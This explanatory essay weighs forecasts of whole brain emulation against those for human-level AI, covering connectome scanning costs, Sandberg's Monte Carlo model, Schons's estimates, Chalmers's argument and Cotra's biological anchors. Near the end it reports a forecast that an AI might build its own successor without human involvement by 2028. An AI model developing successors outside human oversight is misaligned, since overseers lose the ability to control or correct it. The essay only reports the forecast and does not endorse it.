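All of this assumes that five compartments per neuron are enough. The model also has no neuromodulators or glia, and forms no lasting memories. Some of these features would add little computation, since a modulator that changes slowly needs few updates and learning mostly uses memory, which the cluster has to spare. But if a faithful emulation needs the roadmap's 10,000 compartments per neuron, even the corrected figure of 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second requires 15 million H100s, about 75 times as many as the cluster has. Including the cell's chemistry would put the emulation out of reach. Present hardware might then be inadequate even for a team with perfect data. Nobody yet knows how much detail is needed, and finding out will require experiments on small animals rather than a larger cluster.

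## What follows for forecasts of brain emulation and human-level AI

A team with a big enough computer would still lack the measurements needed to emulate a human brain. The date of the first human emulation therefore depends mainly on how soon researchers can get those measurements, and on whether measurements are all they need. If measurements are enough, a forecaster can extrapolate the falling costs of scanning, tracing and computing. If researchers must first work out what the brain's circuits do, the date depends on discoveries, which are much harder to predict. If engineers can train or grow something as capable as a human brain, human-level AI can arrive without brain scanning.

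### What a scan would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. The cost fell 165-fold in about 38 years, halving roughly every five years. Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, wrote in a 2026 essay for Asimov Press that proofreading alone, in which people correct the software's tracing, costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. He calculates that the total cost per neuron has to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human before a whole connectome of either would cost around a billion dollars.

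Starting from $1,000, costs would have to fall a hundredfold to reach the target for the mouse and 100,000-fold to reach the target for the human. If costs kept halving about every five years, that would happen around 2060 for the mouse and around 2110 for the human.

Schons expects automation to beat that trend. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and take up to 17 years. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives $90–260 million. Schons therefore estimates that the first mouse connectome will cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Multiplying by a thousand, he gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome at today's equipment prices,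 and tens of billions for each one after that.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, works out the human scan in more detail. It was posted by "djbinder", who appears to be Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the rough calculations and the writing, and credits the appendices to it. By his figures, scanning a human brain would take one electron microscope 190,000 years and cost around $100 billion in total. Expansion microscopy, which uses light microscopes, would currently take 900,000 microscope-years. Existing optics that are 56 times faster would reduce this to 16,000, and enough microscopes to finish in a year would cost about $4 billion. But those optics don't yet resolve enough detail to trace dense wiring, so the $4 billion estimate assumes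 a microscope that hasn't been built.

Not knowing which molecules matter also makes the scan more expensive. Each round of staining can label four to six kinds of molecule, and time and cost rise with the number of rounds. A team that knew which receptors affect behaviour could stain for only those.

### Sandberg's model of 2014

An early attempt to turn such uncertainties into a probability distribution came from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Each run of Sandberg's model went as follows:

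1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrophysiology and typically varying by one level. This sets the computing power required.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future path for the price of computing, fitted to past data and eventually levelling off, and find the year in which the budget buys enough.
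4. Draw a year within the next 30 in which serious research on scanning begins, and add the time that scanning takes to succeed, about ten years with a standard deviation of ten.
5. Starting from the same year, add the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives once three requirements are met: computing, scanning and neuroscience must all be ready. A run that has computing ready in 2045, scanning in 2037 and neuroscience in 2060 therefore gives 2060. Sandberg generated 100,000 runs, and repeated the exercise with an older record of computer prices.

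| Result | Main data on computing | Older data |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of successful runs arrive by | 2053 | 2047 |
| Half arrive by | 2064 | 2059 |
| Three quarters arrive by | 2080 | 2074 |
| Runs in which computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Computing is the last requirement met | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning is the last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience is the last | 35% | 51% |

Changing the data moved the median by only five years, but it changed the most common bottleneck from computing to neuroscience. The model is therefore poor evidence about which of the two will hold emulation back. Sandberg described it as largely a combination of his own guesses.

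Sandberg's neuroscience input covers the translation of scans into models, which is necessary even for copying a brain. It also assumes that a solution exists. Sandberg called this input the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can tell which past projects the work resembles until they know a good deal about the answer. Someone who agreed with Byrnes would have to add the time needed to understand the circuits, and would have even less basis for estimating it.

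How much warning people would get also depends on whether computing or neuroscience is the last obstacle. If it is computing, emulations of small animals will appear years before a human one. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies of an emulation.

### Schons's estimates and what they assume

Schons gives dates and costs for a sequence of projects, each of which depends on the one before. He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic.

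| Target | Date | Cost | His allowance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish | Three to eight years from 2026 | About $100 million | None stated |
| The first convincing mouse emulation | The 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| The first human emulation | The late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

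With the full allowance, the human emulation could slip to the late 2090s. It would also emulate a generic human brain, since Schons expects to combine data from many individuals.

Schons mostly takes the copying view, since he expects experiments on small animals, rather than a theory of the circuits, to show which details matter. But researchers can't record every neuron in a brain larger than about a cubic millimetre, so for mice and larger animals they would have to infer activity from structure and molecules, an approach Schons calls speculative. His forecast for humans therefore depends on a scientific discovery, although he presents it mainly as a matter of money and engineering.

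Schons also lists plasticity among the things an emulation must have, and hopes that the work on small brains will leave room to study it. He gives it no separate date or budget, and the 2025 report covers it only briefly. Binder takes the forecast to be about a brain with frozen synapses, which might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That is a little unfair, given Schons's list, but Binder is right that nobody has properly costed the learning rules.

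His own attempt shows how uncertain they are. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and measure what had changed. A million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. Binder suspects that small mistakes in the rules for how neurons change would matter a great deal, because drugs and single genetic variants measurably change learning and mood. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as the right person and then gradually change, much as someone does after long use of a drug.

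Neuroscientists surveyed for *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) expected emulation to take much longer. The median dates from the 312 respondents were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The typical respondent therefore expected the worm's 302 neurons to take longer than Schons expects for a fly's 140,000. Part of the gap may be a matter of definition. The survey asked about emulation as a test of whether brain structure stores memories, so respondents may have imagined a copy that remembers its past, which Schons excludes. Only 7% of the general neuroscientists and 12% of the memory specialists contacted replied, and they may not be typical.

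### Does emulation set a latest date for human-level AI?

A working emulation of a human brain would itself be an artificial system with human abilities. The philosopher David Chalmers built an argument on this. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts it:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Humans will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. If they do, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless disasters, lack of interest or deliberate efforts prevent it. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, judged entirely by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether an emulation would be conscious.

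Chalmers defends the second premise by saying that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and therefore any machine made of them. This argument requires no understanding of how the brain works. It supports the claim that human-level AI is possible in principle, but it doesn't help predict when it will arrive. By the roadmap's figures, simulating a brain at the level of single molecules would take more than 10<sup>29</sup> modern chips, so any realistic schedule has to assume that a much coarser model will work.

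A successful human emulation would count as human-level AI, so the probability of human-level AI by a given year can't be lower than the probability of emulation by that year. In Sandberg's main results, 80% of runs succeeded, and half of those succeeded by 2064. If those numbers are right, the chance of human-level AI by 2064 is at least 40%. This doesn't make the expected date of emulation the latest date for human-level AI, and Chalmers doesn't treat it as one.

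That is a minimum probability, which is much weaker than a deadline. Someone who prefers the neuroscientists' median of 2125 learns almost nothing from it about this century. The emulation also has to be good enough to count as human-level, and few people would say that of a model with frozen synapses, which couldn't learn a job. And a project costing tens of billions of dollars might never find a funder, which is an example of the lack of interest Chalmers describes.

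Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought emulation, machine learning or artificial evolution might lead to it, and did not predict which would do so first.

### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasters have also used the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI needs, without proposing to copy it. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It starts from Carlsmith's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second could match what the brain does. A person's first 32 years last about a billion seconds, so one estimate of the computing needed to train such a system is

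10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Cotra treated this as a low estimate. For others, she imagined a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, and used trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation its training would need. Her high estimate was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. She then estimated when somebody could afford each amount. Her median date for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

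Cotra's method doesn't require a connectome, a model of a neuron or a theory of the cortex. She uses the brain only to show that a certain amount of computing is enough for a certain level of ability. Engineers would still have to find a program that uses that computing well, and she assumed they would find it by training. Someone who thinks copying a brain is hopeless can therefore accept her method.

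The method's weakness is that an equal amount of computing doesn't guarantee equal ability. The largest AI training runs had passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations by 2023, but the resulting systems still couldn't do everything an adult can. Chalmers had already warned against predicting AI from hardware trends, because he thought finding the right algorithms was the main difficulty.

### Brain-like AI from reverse-engineering

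If Byrnes is right that emulation requires reverse-engineering, emulation is unlikely to arrive much before human-level AI. The kind of emulation he describes needs both the brain's learning algorithms and a scan of one person's brain, while brain-like AI needs only the algorithms, since the system can learn for itself.

The AI would still need training, which an emulation would already have had in life, so the emulation could come first if the scan were ready and the project kept its results secret. Byrnes thinks any such lead would last a couple of years at most. People would also start altering the algorithms, for instance by giving the cortex ten times as many neurons. Chalmers made the related point that emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. A readable algorithm would be much easier to improve.

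Copying a brain without understanding it could reverse this order. A team might produce a working human emulation that nobody could explain, and do so before anyone could build brain-like AI. Byrnes would welcome this on safety grounds but doubts it can happen.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* extends the worry to research that stops short of emulation, arguing that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would mostly help people build more capable AI. Binder, however, estimates that $100 million spent on emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by about a day, because recent progress in AI owes very little to neuroscience. The disagreement is largely about AI. Byrnes doesn't expect large language models to reach human level, which leaves an important role for ideas taken from the brain. Binder expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably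 within 5 to 10, with little contribution from neuroscience.

### Emulation after human-level AI

Binder argues that AI will come first and that emulation will then take at least about a year more. Very capable AI could trace neurons and design experiments almost without cost, but it couldn't make cells grow or chemicals soak into tissue much faster. He divides the remaining work into stages:

| Stage | Time | What limits the speed |
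|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 months | Any mistake means another round of tests |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue and imaging it |

The stages must mostly happen in order, because testing on mice is meant to reveal any missing measurement before a scan destroys a person's brain. The stages add up to between 7 and 20 months. Binder's most optimistic total is about 6 months, assuming about $10 billion of equipment, but he thinks more than 12 months is more likely.

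Binder's one-year schedule looks more like a minimum than a forecast. He assumes that a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human level, has removed every obstacle that isn't physical. The wait would probably be longer after an AI that was only as good as a human researcher. He also assumes that a few batches of experiments will be enough to work out the learning rules, which he elsewhere calls the critical uncertainty.

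Someone would also have to want an emulation enough to pay for it. Binder estimates that one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run at the rental price of the chips. An hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a well-paid person's work, and AI would presumably cost less than the person.

### How emulation could come sooner

The best argument for expecting brain emulation earlier is that AI will remove the most laborious step before it reaches human level. In the largest mapped piece of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, which no budget could cover. Schons reports that many experts expect software to take over this work soon, which would remove the largest obstacle to a human connectome.

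He doubts that AI will speed up the rest as much, because the work involves dozens of steps that depend on each other and much of it is handling tissue. Suppose a programme would take 20 years and tracing accounts for half of that time. Even instantaneous tracing would save only ten years.

The other possibility is much larger funding, which would help most if copying a brain without understanding it is enough to emulate it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and Binder puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The researcher known as davidad has proposed an "uploading moonshot", which Sandberg and others debated in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. Binder argues that a field this small couldn't quickly absorb even a billion dollars, because training people and building laboratories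 takes years. He accepts that spending hundreds of billions, as the AI industry does, would bring emulation meaningfully closer.

### Setting the dates side by side

Recent forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, partly because they define it differently. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly 60% odds that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July 2026 the community forecast on the site Metaculus put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, is at the slow end. It asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

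| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI builds its successor without humans | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a long Turing test, does well on academic and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Binder | Artificial general intelligence, not precisely defined | Probably 2031–2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
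| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, optimistically |
| Sandberg | A human emulation | 2064, if ever |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A human emulation | 2125 |

Binder's claim that the dates for AI and for emulation have essentially no overlap is too strong, because the institute's experts put AI at 2050, slightly later than Schons's date for a human emulation. But Schons's date is optimistic, while the experts' date is a median. Adding Schons's own allowance of 20 to 50 years moves the emulation to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

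If the fast forecasts are right, both general AI and brain emulation could arrive earlier. If general AI arrived in 2032 and quickly improved enough to do what Binder describes, a human emulation might follow in the mid-2030s, well before Schons expects one but still after general AI. Emulation would come first only if AI progress slowed sharply for about 20 years while a field of a few hundred people solved scanning, plasticity and how to infer function from structure, roughly on Schons's optimistic schedule.
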